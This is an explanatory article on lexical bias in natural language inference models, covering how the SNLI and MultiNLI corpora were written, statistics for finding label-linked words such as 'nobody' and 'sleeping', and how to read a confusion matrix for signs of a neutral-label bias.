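# Lexical bias in natural language inference models: finding it, measuring it and judging what it does to benchmark scores

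## Natural language inference, its three labels and its two main corpora

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence implies about another. A model is given a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis, and it assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it could be either. Many NLI models were trained on two large collections of sentence pairs, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2017), for which paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Models picked up the workers' habits of wording, a problem researchers call lexical bias, and a model that relies on these habits can score well while making little use of the premise.

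Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." Here are three hypotheses, one for each label:

- "There are animals outdoors." (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." (contradiction)

To label the first hypothesis for the intended reason, a model needs to have learned that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors. For the second, it has to recognize that the premise leaves open how old the dogs are and why they are running. For the third, it has to take "the pets" to be the same two dogs and know that a dog can't run and sit at once. All three inferences use the premise, but a model could also label the third hypothesis without it. If most training hypotheses containing "couch" were contradictions, that word alone would be enough, and the answer would be scored as correct either way.

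### From two sentences to one answer

The standard NLI model is a fine-tuned encoder: a network such as BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA that first learns general patterns of English from a large body of text and then trains further on labelled sentence pairs. Software joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a separator between them, and cuts it into words and pieces of words. The network turns the sequence into a list of numbers, *z*. Because both sentences go in together, it can relate any word of one to any word of the other. A final layer converts *z* into three scores, one per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, writes the last step as

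p = softmax(Uz + c), where softmax(r)ⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)

with U and c standing for numbers that the model learns. Suppose the couch hypothesis gets scores of 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. The probabilities come out at 9%, 24% and 67%. The highest wins, so the model's answer is contradiction.

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the gold label, the label that counts as correct. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.41 in the example. This quantity depends only on the probability, so the network can lower it just as well by using a feature of the hypothesis alone as by comparing the two sentences, provided the feature predicts the label in the training data.

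Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. It doesn't reflect the model's confidence, so if the gold label is contradiction and the model predicts neutral, the error counts the same whether the model gave neutral a probability of 51% or 98%. Errors also count the same whichever wrong label the model predicts.

### How SNLI was made

Before 2015, hand-labelled NLI collections were small, many with under a thousand examples. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs, which was meant to be big enough to train neural networks. Nearly all its premises are photo captions from the earlier Flickr30k collection. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a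 caption without the photo and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. This gives equal numbers of the three labels almost automatically. It also means that workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they had already been given, and repeated the task for one caption after another.

The instructions included the example above, with the dogs in the field. Workers therefore saw a true caption that replaced "dogs" with the more general "animals", a possible caption that added a purpose (catching a stick), and a false caption that put the animals indoors on a couch. A separate page of advice warned against reusing one sentence for many captions, which some workers had done. Hypotheses had no minimum length and averaged 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 14.1 for the premises.

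Bowman and colleagues then checked the labels of about a tenth of the pairs. Four more workers, from a trusted group of about 30, labelled each of these pairs, which made five labels with the original author's. A label became the gold label if at least three of the five agreed on it. In about 2% of cases no label got three votes, and researchers leave those pairs out of training and testing. Studies of SNLI therefore usually report on 9,842 development items and 9,824 test items, although each set began with 10,000.

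For example, one development item has the premise "An older and younger man smiling" and a hypothesis about two men laughing at cats on the floor. Four of the five labels were neutral and one was entailment, so the gold label is neutral.

The check covered every development and test pair but only about 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs. The other 513,000 or so have only the label the worker was aiming for when writing the sentence. On the checked pairs, the gold label matched the worker's intended label 91.2% of the time, so the training labels are mostly sound, though noisier than the test labels.

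### What MultiNLI changed

SNLI's premises are photo captions, which describe visible scenes in simple sentences and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. By 2017 the best models were also within a few points of human accuracy on it. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI), with about 433,000 sentence pairs, to address both problems. Its premises come from ten genres of American English. Five (fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine articles, telephone calls and travel guides) appear in both training and testing. The other five, which include face-to-face conversations and the 9/11 Commission's report, appear only in the development and test sets. Results are therefore reported separately for "matched" genres, which are in the training data, and "mismatched"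 genres, which are not.

These sentences are harder to label. For example, one premise from *Slate*, "I am a lacto-vegetarian", is paired with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The gold label is neutral because the premise gives no reason for the diet, but one of the four people who checked the pair chose entailment.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
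| Development and test pairs | 10,000 each | 20,000 each |
| Average premise length (words) | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Workers who contributed | about 2,500 | 387 |
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Gold label is the author's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Workers wrote the hypotheses for MultiNLI in almost the same way as those for SNLI. For each premise, they wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation it described, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, following prompts adapted to the genre. Any habits that come from being asked to write false sentences were therefore as likely to affect MultiNLI as SNLI.

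Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI's test set and 36.5% on MultiNLI's matched test set, so the baseline is roughly a third. In 2017 ESIM, then a leading model, reached 86.7% on SNLI and 72.3% on MultiNLI. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, measured 89.07% on SNLI and 81.51% on MultiNLI for ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million parameters, and 93.12% and 90.55% for the much larger RoBERTa-large. Large language models now reach this range on MultiNLI with only an instruction and no fine-tuning on the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B, 88.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and 81.5% for GPT-4o, compared with 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base.

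### Two forms of lexical bias

*Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (Zhou and Bansal, 2020) applies the term lexical bias to models that rely on superficial features of the words, either certain words in the hypothesis that suggest contradiction or a large overlap between the two sentences that suggests entailment. In work on model errors, the term tends to cover two tendencies that need different tests.

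Word-level bias is a model's tendency to favour a label because a certain word is present, whatever the other sentence contains. "Couch" may be one such word. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" in part of SNLI's training data were contradictions. If the premise is "Two dogs are asleep on the sofa" and the hypothesis is "The pets are on a couch," the right label is entailment, but a model with this bias would still lean towards contradiction, perhaps enough to get the item wrong. The 81% figure describes the data and does not establish that any particular model has the bias. Testing for that requires varying the word or the premise and measuring how the model's probabilities change.

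Label-level bias is a model's tendency to give one label too often, either overall or when it is wrong. It need not be caused by any single word. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from MultiNLI items and gave the remaining text to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, which returned the same label for 87% of them. Even with the sentences intact, the model gave its most frequent label to 52% of the items. No label is correct for much more than a third of MultiNLI, so at least 15% of the items must have received that label wrongly.

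A model's tendency to predict neutral can also be confined to its errors. Aluguvelly replaced content words in SNLI with emoji missing from ELECTRA-small's vocabulary, so the model received each one as an unknown symbol. It then labelled 405 contradictions (12%) as neutral and 10% as entailment. Aluguvelly describes the model as defaulting to neutral when key words disappear, which seems a bit strong for the contradictions given these figures.

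The two forms can occur separately. If "couch" pushes a model towards contradiction and "also" pushes it towards neutral (an example Zhou and Bansal mention), the effects may cancel out, and a count of the model's answers will look balanced. A model can also overuse neutral for reasons unrelated to vocabulary, such as a general lack of confidence. Terms in the literature don't reliably distinguish the two forms. Aluguvelly, for example, uses "label-level artifacts" for correlations between words and labels, which belong to the word-level form.

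### Why a missed contradiction matters

People use NLI models to check claims. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) lists several such uses, including fact verification, detecting unsupported statements in generated text, and tracing a text to its sources. The evidence serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Entailment then means that the evidence supports the claim, contradiction means that it refutes the claim, and neutral means that it does neither. If a model labels a contradiction as neutral, a claim that the evidence refutes is treated as unproven.

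How much harm this does depends on how the system uses the three probabilities. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that splits a generated response into single claims and compares each with many passages of the source. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability across the passages minus its highest contradiction probability across them. If any claim scores zero or below, the system flags the whole response. Otherwise, it takes the geometric mean of the scores, subtracts it from 1, and flags the response if the result is 0.5 or more.

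Suppose a response has ten claims, nine with a score of 0.95 and one that the source contradicts. If the encoder detects the contradiction, the tenth score is negative and the response is flagged. If the encoder instead puts nearly everything on neutral, with 5% for entailment and 3% for contradiction, the tenth score is 0.02, the final figure is about 0.35, and the response passes. In a response of only three claims, the same mistake would give a figure of 0.74, and the response would still be flagged. Neutral can also be the most probable label when contradiction has, say, 30% and entailment 5%. The score is then still negative, and the wrong label has no effect because HallDetect does not use it.

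Other systems treat neutral and contradiction alike. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, used a small NLI model to compare claims about a video with captions of the frames they cited, and accepted only entailment as support. The model caught 11 invented claims in answers to trick questions, labelling 7 neutral and 4 contradiction. A checker that looked only for contradictions would have missed the 7 neutral ones. The sample is tiny (40 claims about one animated film), and some of the neutral labels were probably correct, since a caption that doesn't mention a car does not contradict a claim that there is a blue car.

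Fine-tuned encoders are no longer the obvious choice for such work. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) compared one with three open language models on 2,035 scientific claims. The best of the three, Qwen3 8B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 (an average over the three verdicts that penalises both misses and false alarms), against 0.32 for the encoder. Part of that gap comes from how they combined the encoder's outputs. Their rule dropped the neutral probability, rescaled the other two to add up to 1, and returned "not enough evidence" only if both then fell between 0.48 and 0.52, although that verdict was correct for half the claims. Encoders still appeal because they need only modest hardware. The one in HallDetect takes up less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on a consumer graphics card.

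## How clues to the label get into the wording, and how to find them

Any single word that predicts the label in SNLI has to be in the hypothesis. Workers wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis for each caption used as a premise, so a word in a premise occurs about equally often with all three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly. They then counted how often words occurred with each label and inferred from the counts how the workers had written the hypotheses.

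### What the workers tended to write

For entailment, workers made the caption vaguer. Dogs became animals, guitars became instruments, and a beach became "outdoors". Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and dropped words that showed a person's gender. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, and its true caption is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." This approach is sensible because a vaguer sentence is true in more situations, but it concentrates words like "outdoors", "instrument" and "least" in the entailment label.

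A neutral hypothesis has to add something that the caption leaves open. Workers often added a quality ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("first", "favorite") or a reason, as in the neutral hypothesis that the bamboo seller is working to help provide for her family. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found the same pattern in pairs of adjacent words, with "waiting for", "practicing for" and "is winning" all pointing to neutral. A caption rarely mentions what people are practising for, so a worker can usually add it without repeating or contradicting the caption.

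Workers had two main shortcuts for writing contradictions. One was negation, with words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". The other was to name an activity that rules out whatever the caption describes, such as sleeping, which rules out nearly everything. In one example from Bowman and colleagues, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists ten frequent words that strongly mark contradiction in SNLI's development set. They include "sleeping", "asleep", "sleeps", "nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty". "Cat" is also on the list, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

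Even the words most strongly linked to a label are fairly rare. "Sleeping", for example, appears in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues infer from this that workers used many different shortcuts, so a list of ten or twenty words will miss much of the bias.

Hypothesis length is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. This fits the habits above, because adding a purpose takes extra words, while deleting words from a caption usually leaves something true. All the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise for 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of other pairs. A model needs both sentences to use this overlap, but it can do so by matching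 words without processing their meaning. Length is a weaker clue in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres are more varied.

### Why so many workers wrote alike

The example with the two dogs, which every SNLI worker saw, follows most of these habits. Its true caption drops the number of dogs, and its words for animals and the outdoors are among the strongest marks of entailment in the finished corpus. Its neutral caption adds a purpose, and its false caption describes an incompatible activity. Gururangan and colleagues think that the example primed the workers. The match is close, but these may also be the easiest ways to do the task, and the designers may have thought of them for the same reason as the workers.

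Other tasks provide better evidence of priming. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets, most of them for question answering and none for NLI. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of wording, and so did about 60% of the items workers then wrote. The researchers then asked ten people to write questions with and without examples. With examples, the share of questions containing "how long" rose from 38% to 68% in a task about how long events last, and the share containing "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32% in a task about what expressions in a text refer to. The sample was small, but the effect was large in both tasks. Language models may copy in a similar way, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that "sitting" and "couch" mark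 contradiction in hypotheses that the model Mistral wrote from SNLI's instructions.

However, the example can't explain why negation is one of the clearest marks of contradiction in SNLI, because its false caption contains none. Asking people to write a false sentence from scratch may be enough to make them use negation.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, tested the effect of the writing procedure directly. Nineteen professional annotators wrote 8,500 training pairs under each of five procedures, with regular feedback that discouraged systematic patterns. When annotators started from an empty box, as MultiNLI's had, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. When the box already held a copy of the premise for them to edit, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared.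 The highest-scoring clue was then "years", and only 135 of its 239 uses were in neutral hypotheses. Many annotators worked under several procedures in turn, so they had already received more feedback by the time they used the later ones. That could explain some of the improvement, but I doubt it explains most of it.

### What selective writing does to a dataset

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out how such habits affect the frequency of each word under each label. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input, such as one word, carries any information about the label. Every word would then occur with each label half the time if there were two equally common labels, or a third of the time with SNLI's three.

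Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and that a writer builds a dataset as follows:

1. The writer draws an item at random from a pool in which a certain word occurs equally often with A and with B.
2. If the item contains the word and has label B, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and draws again.
3. The writer keeps every other item.

Take *r* = 0.5 and 200 draws that contain the word, 100 with each label. The writer keeps all 100 with label A and about 50 with label B, so two thirds of the kept items have label A. The replacement draws come from the same pool under the same rule, and they leave that ratio unchanged. In general,

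p(A given the word) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

The share of the word's examples that have label A is 0.5 with no rejection, 0.91 when the rejection rate *r* is 0.9, and 1 when *r* is 1. The word's frequency in the pool cancels out, so the same rate of rejection skews rare and common words equally.

Gardner and colleagues don't present this as a description of how workers think. Someone who needs a false caption probably chooses the word "nobody" rather than discarding true captions that contain it. Discarding captions makes a word rarer overall, whereas choosing the word makes it more common, but both can produce the same skew between labels. With three labels, the formula becomes 1/(3 − 2*r*) if the writer rejects both unwanted labels at the same rate. Proebsting and Poliak found that 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" in their part of SNLI were contradictions, which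 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.9.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. If *n* items contain the word, the observed share of label A varies around 1/(2 − r), and the usual formula for the variance of a proportion, p(1 − p)/n, gives

variance = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

For *r* = 0.5 and 100 items, the standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points. For 10,000 items it is 0.47 points. The share settles ever more closely on 67%, when an unbiased dataset would have 50%. (The formula in *Competency Problems* squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which appears to be a slip. With no bias it would give 1/(16n), while the paper's own significance test uses the correct 1/(4n). The argument survives, because the variance shrinks with *n* either way.)

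More data also makes tiny biases detectable. An *r* of 0.02 moves the share to only 50.5%. That would be indistinguishable from chance among 1,000 occurrences, but ten standard deviations from 50% among a million. The number of words that fail a significance test therefore depends on the dataset's size as well as its bias. Gardner and colleagues found that far fewer words failed in a 24% sample of SNLI than in the full dataset. Anyone comparing two corpora by this count should first cut them to the same size.

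Hiring more writers helps only if their habits differ, so that one writer's fondness for a word can offset another's avoidance of it. Habits that come from shared instructions, or from being asked to write a false sentence, don't cancel out.

### Two ways to score a word

Researchers mostly use two statistics to find these words. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

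PMI = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))] = log [p(label given word) / p(label)]

A PMI of zero means that the word carries no information about that label. The z-statistic instead measures how surprising the observed share would be if the word had no link to the label. For three equally common labels,

z = (p − 1/3) / √((2/9)/n)

where *p* is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, *n* is the number of occurrences, and 2/9 is 1/3 × 2/3. The result is a number of standard deviations.

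Proebsting and Poliak give counts for about a third of SNLI's training premises. "Nobody", with a capital letter, occurs 592 times and has the label contradiction 93% of the time. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

- "Nobody": PMI = log(0.93 / 0.333) = 1.03, and z = 0.597 / 0.0194 = 31
- "sleeping": PMI = log(0.84 / 0.333) = 0.92, and z = 0.507 / 0.0113 = 45

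PMI ranks "Nobody" first, while the z-statistic ranks "sleeping" first. PMI depends only on the share of a word's occurrences that are labelled contradiction, while z multiplies that share's gap from a third by the square root of the number of occurrences. "Nobody" is the more reliable clue, but "sleeping" appears more often and accompanies about 885 more contradictions than expected by chance, compared with about 353 for "Nobody".

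The 93% may be too low, because Román Jaimes counted the pair "nobody is" 1,784 times in the full training set, always in contradictions. But even at 100%, "Nobody" would have a z of only 34 in the smaller sample, so the order would stay the same.

Other statistics give frequency more or less weight. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the number of times the word and label occur together. Román Jaimes proposes LF-LMI, which multiplies PMI by the logarithm of that number. The three word pairs below come from the full training set and are scored for contradiction. The PMI and z values, and the LF-LMI value for "in the", can be calculated from the counts.

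| Word pair | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | LF-LMI | z | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 8.26 | 60 | 1,962 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 7.75 | 68 | 3,097 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 2.2 | 33 | 3,269 |

Román Jaimes regards the high LMI of "in the" as noise because the pair predicts contradiction less than half the time. That is reasonable when choosing phrases to build test items around. But a z-score of 33 is far beyond chance, and a model that combines many weak clues could use this one. The better statistic depends on whether the aim is to find a few blatant clues or everything a model might learn from.

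PMI also overrates rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score. To counter this, Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to every count of a word with a label. A word with five occurrences, all in contradictions, then drops from a share of 100% to 105/305, or 34%. With this much smoothing, the score also depends on how often a word occurs. On Proebsting and Poliak's counts, it would lower "Nobody" to 73% and "sleeping" to 77%, reversing their order. On the full training set, with about three times as many occurrences, "Nobody" would stay ahead.

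Both statistics need the right baseline. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lexical Irregularities in Hypothesis-Only Models of Natural Language Inference*, studied a dataset with two labels in which about 65% of the development items were "not entailed". The word "stock" doesn't help a model predict this label, because 66% of its occurrences have it, which is almost exactly the share for the dataset as a whole. The paper nevertheless lists "stock" among the frequent words that could help. "That" is a real clue, because 82% of its occurrences have the label.

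Testing many words at once creates false alarms. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and a test at the 1% level would flag about 280 of them by chance even if no word were linked to any label. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. This raises the required z from 2.3 to about 5. To qualify, a word with 100 occurrences must then have about 57% of them under one label, while a word with 1,000 needs 41% and one with 10,000 needs 36%. A very large number of SNLI's words still qualify, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which have the highest z for neutral.

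The results for words that score just above the threshold are somewhat doubtful. The test treats every occurrence as independent, but SNLI's workers each wrote many hypotheses and some reused their sentences, so one prolific worker's favourite phrase could push a word over the threshold. This doesn't affect the conclusions about "Nobody" and "sleeping", whose scores are several times higher than the threshold.

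### Whether a model absorbs these words

Gardner and colleagues tested whether ALBERT-base, a small encoder, learns these links when fine-tuned on SNLI. They assigned every word with at least 20 occurrences to the label for which it had the highest z. For each label, they selected the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They fed each word to the model alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities for the word's assigned label.

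High-scoring words raised that probability more than low-scoring ones did. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The researchers ran the same test with RoBERTa-base on RTE, an older NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, and found a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment. They think the smaller dataset probably explains this, although the model was different too.

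The averages may understate what the model learned about hypotheses, because half of the inputs put the word in the premise, where SNLI's words carry almost no information about the label. But a single word next to an empty sentence is nothing like the model's training data, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently in context. A 12-point shift from a word alone could disappear when a clear premise supports a different label. The experiment is good evidence that the model had linked words to labels, but it doesn't show how many answers on ordinary items depend on those links.

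### Whether some of the links are legitimate

Negation can affect whether one sentence contradicts another, so it would be odd to want a model to ignore it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make this objection precise with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another suitable word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an item with a different label would change that item's label to the one in question.

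A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because changing "Spielberg" to another name doesn't change the verdict. By contrast, "not" is necessary in one of their examples, where the premise is about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow." Deleting "not" removes the contradiction, so a model should change its answer. But the word isn't sufficient, since many sentences with "not" are true. A model goes wrong only if it answers "contradiction" whenever the word is there.

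Word counts can't show whether a word makes a sentence a contradiction or just tends to appear in contradictions. In the development data that Poliak and colleagues examined, "no" and "cat" each appeared in contradictions 84% of the time. If the premise is about a dog running, "A cat is running" is a contradiction, and it remains one when "horse" replaces "cat". "No dog is running" is also a contradiction, but it stops being one when "a" replaces "no".

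Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, adds that links between words and labels don't require biased writers. Suppose people review pizza with only two adjectives, "great" and "disappointing", and negate the adjective in 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. "Great" then occurs in positive reviews 90% of the time, because most people say what they mean directly. For both the adjectives and the negation to be uninformative, people would have to negate half of their statements, which no one does. Eisenstein concludes that picking out the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

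Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" usually signals a positive review, and that a system built only to sort reviews should use it. But they argue that a test of language understanding shouldn't reward a model for deciding on that word alone, because a competent reader knows it can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence and wouldn't decide that way. The argument seems stronger for NLI than for reviews, because an NLI label describes a relation between two sentences. For example, "Nobody is in the street" is false if the premise mentions a crowd there and true if the premise calls the street empty.

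As a standard for data, though, the rule is both very hard to meet and too weak. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows the weakness with four training phrases, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the rule. But a model can memorise the four phrases and their labels, then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs as well would only move the problem to longer phrases, and a dataset with every combination balanced would leave nothing to learn.

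Joshi and colleagues' distinction is probably more useful for checking a model than a rule against all correlations. A high PMI or z identifies a word worth testing, and the right test depends on the word. With "cat", the tester can substitute another animal that the premise also rules out, and the model's answer should stay the same. With "no", the tester has to keep the word and change the premise so that the hypothesis becomes true, and the model's answer should change too.

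## Reading the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts a model's answers separately for each gold label. Unlike accuracy, which is a single figure for all items, it shows which labels the model mixes up and in which direction. Researchers who suspect a label-level bias usually check it first.

Phan (2026), in *The Challenge of Debiasing NLI Models*, makes a good worked example, because the paper gives every error count and draws a conclusion that the counts don't really support. Phan fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on SNLI for three epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the 9,842 development items that have a gold label. Accuracy was 89.69%, with 1,015 errors:

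- 231 C→N (contradictions that the model called neutral)
- 224 N→E
- 221 E→N
- 207 N→C
- 66 E→C
- 66 C→E

Phan identifies contradictions misclassified as neutral (C→N) as the most common error and suggests, after reading some examples, that the model defaults to neutral when the two sentences share words, concepts or actions. The counts are enough to test whether the model leans towards neutral, but explaining why it misses particular contradictions requires other evidence.

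### Checking that the counts add up

The printed matrix has 3,009 correct entailments, 2,792 correct neutrals and 2,915 correct contradictions. Adding the 1,015 errors gives 9,731 items, 111 short of the full 9,842. The error counts are probably right, because 1,015 errors in 9,842 items gives an accuracy of 89.69%, and a second table in the paper repeats all six error counts. If so, the mistake is in the counts of correct answers.

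These can be calculated by subtracting the model's errors on each gold label from the number of items with that label. A Stanford course notebook by Potts (2020) lists 3,329 entailments, 3,235 neutrals and 3,278 contradictions in SNLI's development set. The number of correct entailments is therefore 3,329 − 221 − 66 = 3,042. The model also got 2,804 neutrals and 2,981 contradictions right, for a total of 8,827, or 89.69% of the set's 9,842 items.

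| Gold label | Predicted E | Predicted N | Predicted C | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3,042 | 221 | 66 | 3,329 | 91.4% |
| Neutral | 224 | 2,804 | 207 | 3,235 | 86.7% |
| Contradiction | 66 | 231 | 2,981 | 3,278 | 90.9% |
| Total | 3,332 | 3,256 | 3,254 | 9,842 | |
| Precision | 91.3% | 86.1% | 91.6% | | |

In a smaller slip, Phan states that 875 errors involve the neutral label, but the four counts add up to 883, or 87% of all errors. Neither slip matters much here. Even the printed rows would give recall figures within 0.2 percentage points of those in the table.

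Adding up the rows can also reveal a more serious problem: mislabelled axes. Some papers put the gold labels in the rows and others put them in the columns. Bhullar (2023), in *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks*, heads a matrix "Predicted/Actual", which suggests that the rows are the model's answers. But the rows add up to 3,329, 3,235 and 3,278, so they must be the gold labels. The model labelled 1,803 entailment examples as neutral, but a reader who trusted the heading would think it had labelled 1,803 neutral examples as entailment.

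### Recall, precision and how often a model uses a label

Recall and precision both start from the number of correct answers for a label:

recall = correct answers for the label / items with that gold label

precision = correct answers for the label / all the model's answers with that label

Neither recall nor precision is enough alone. *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2025) includes a BERT-based model that failed in training and labelled all 9,960 test items "entailment". Its recall for entailment was 100%, but its precision was 35.4%, the share of items that were entailments.

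Recall divided by precision equals the number of times the model used a label divided by the number of items that have that label in the answer key, because the count of correct answers cancels. A ratio above 1 means that the model uses the label too often. Since papers often report precision and recall but no matrix, this is a handy way to check for a label-level bias. For example, Potts reports 72.5% precision and 67.2% recall on neutral for a simple older classifier that looks at pairs of words, one from each sentence. The ratio is 0.93. On the same 9,842 items, the classifier answered "neutral" about 3,000 times, although 3,235 items were neutral.

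ELECTRA-small is worst at the neutral label, with a recall of 86.7% and a precision of 86.1%, but it barely overpredicts it. The model answered "neutral" 3,256 times, 21 more than the number of neutral items, which is a ratio of 1.006.

### Whether the model defaults to neutral

The evidence for a default looks weaker across all three labels than it does for contradictions alone. The model mislabeled 297 contradictions, 231 of them (78%) as neutral, and 287 entailments, 221 of them (77%) as neutral. It mislabeled neutral items as entailment 224 times and as contradiction 207 times.

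As a share of the items with each gold label, the four kinds of error that involve neutral are almost equally common:

- C→N: 7.0%
- N→E: 6.9%
- E→N: 6.6%
- N→C: 6.4%

Errors between entailment and contradiction are much rarer, at 2.0% in each direction.

One would expect this pattern if the items lay on a line from contradiction to entailment, with neutral in the middle. A small error could then move an item into a neighbouring label, but mistaking a contradiction for an entailment would take an error larger than the whole width of neutral. Neutral also has two borders while the other labels have one each, which would explain why the model does worst on it. Other models make similar errors. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested several language models on sentences about category theory, a branch of mathematics. These models rarely confused contradiction with entailment, but most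 struggled with neutral, and Llama 3 got only 48% of the neutral pairs right.

The line roughly describes how models go wrong, but it doesn't work well as a definition of neutral. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) re-examined UNLI, in which people placed SNLI items on a continuous scale of probability. Their ratings for entailment and contradiction clustered at opposite ends, as expected, but their ratings for neutral items covered the whole scale from 0 to 1. Some of this spread may come from people not knowing where to put neutral items, but some of it seems right. If two dogs are running through a field, it is likely that they have an owner and unlikely that they are both called Rex, but both hypotheses are neutral.

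Many C→N errors (contradictions labelled "neutral") can come from a preference for answering "neutral" or from difficulty telling the two classes apart. Psychologists face the same problem when a person or an animal has to choose among several responses. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) was written to separate a preference for one response from the ability to perceive the difference between stimuli.

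Comparing the errors into neutral with the errors out of it is a simple way to separate a preference for neutral from trouble telling it apart from another label. Trouble telling two labels apart produces errors in both directions, while a preference for neutral produces more errors into neutral than out of it. Suppose a model had low confidence on 200 items of each label and answered "neutral" to all 600. It would make 400 errors into neutral and none out of it, and it would get the 200 neutral items right by luck. ELECTRA-small made 452 errors into neutral (231 + 221) and 431 out of it (224 + 207).

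The surplus of 21 is too small to be evidence of a default. If each of the 883 errors was equally likely to go either way, the standard error of the difference would be √883, or about 30. The surplus would need to be about 60, nearly 2% of the neutral items, to be distinguishable from chance. The model could therefore still have a weak default, but the matrix gives no evidence of one.

Between contradiction and neutral, there are 231 C→N errors and 207 N→C errors, a difference of 24 with a standard error of √438, or about 21. If the two errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. C→N is also only seven errors ahead of N→E, so it could easily rank first by chance.

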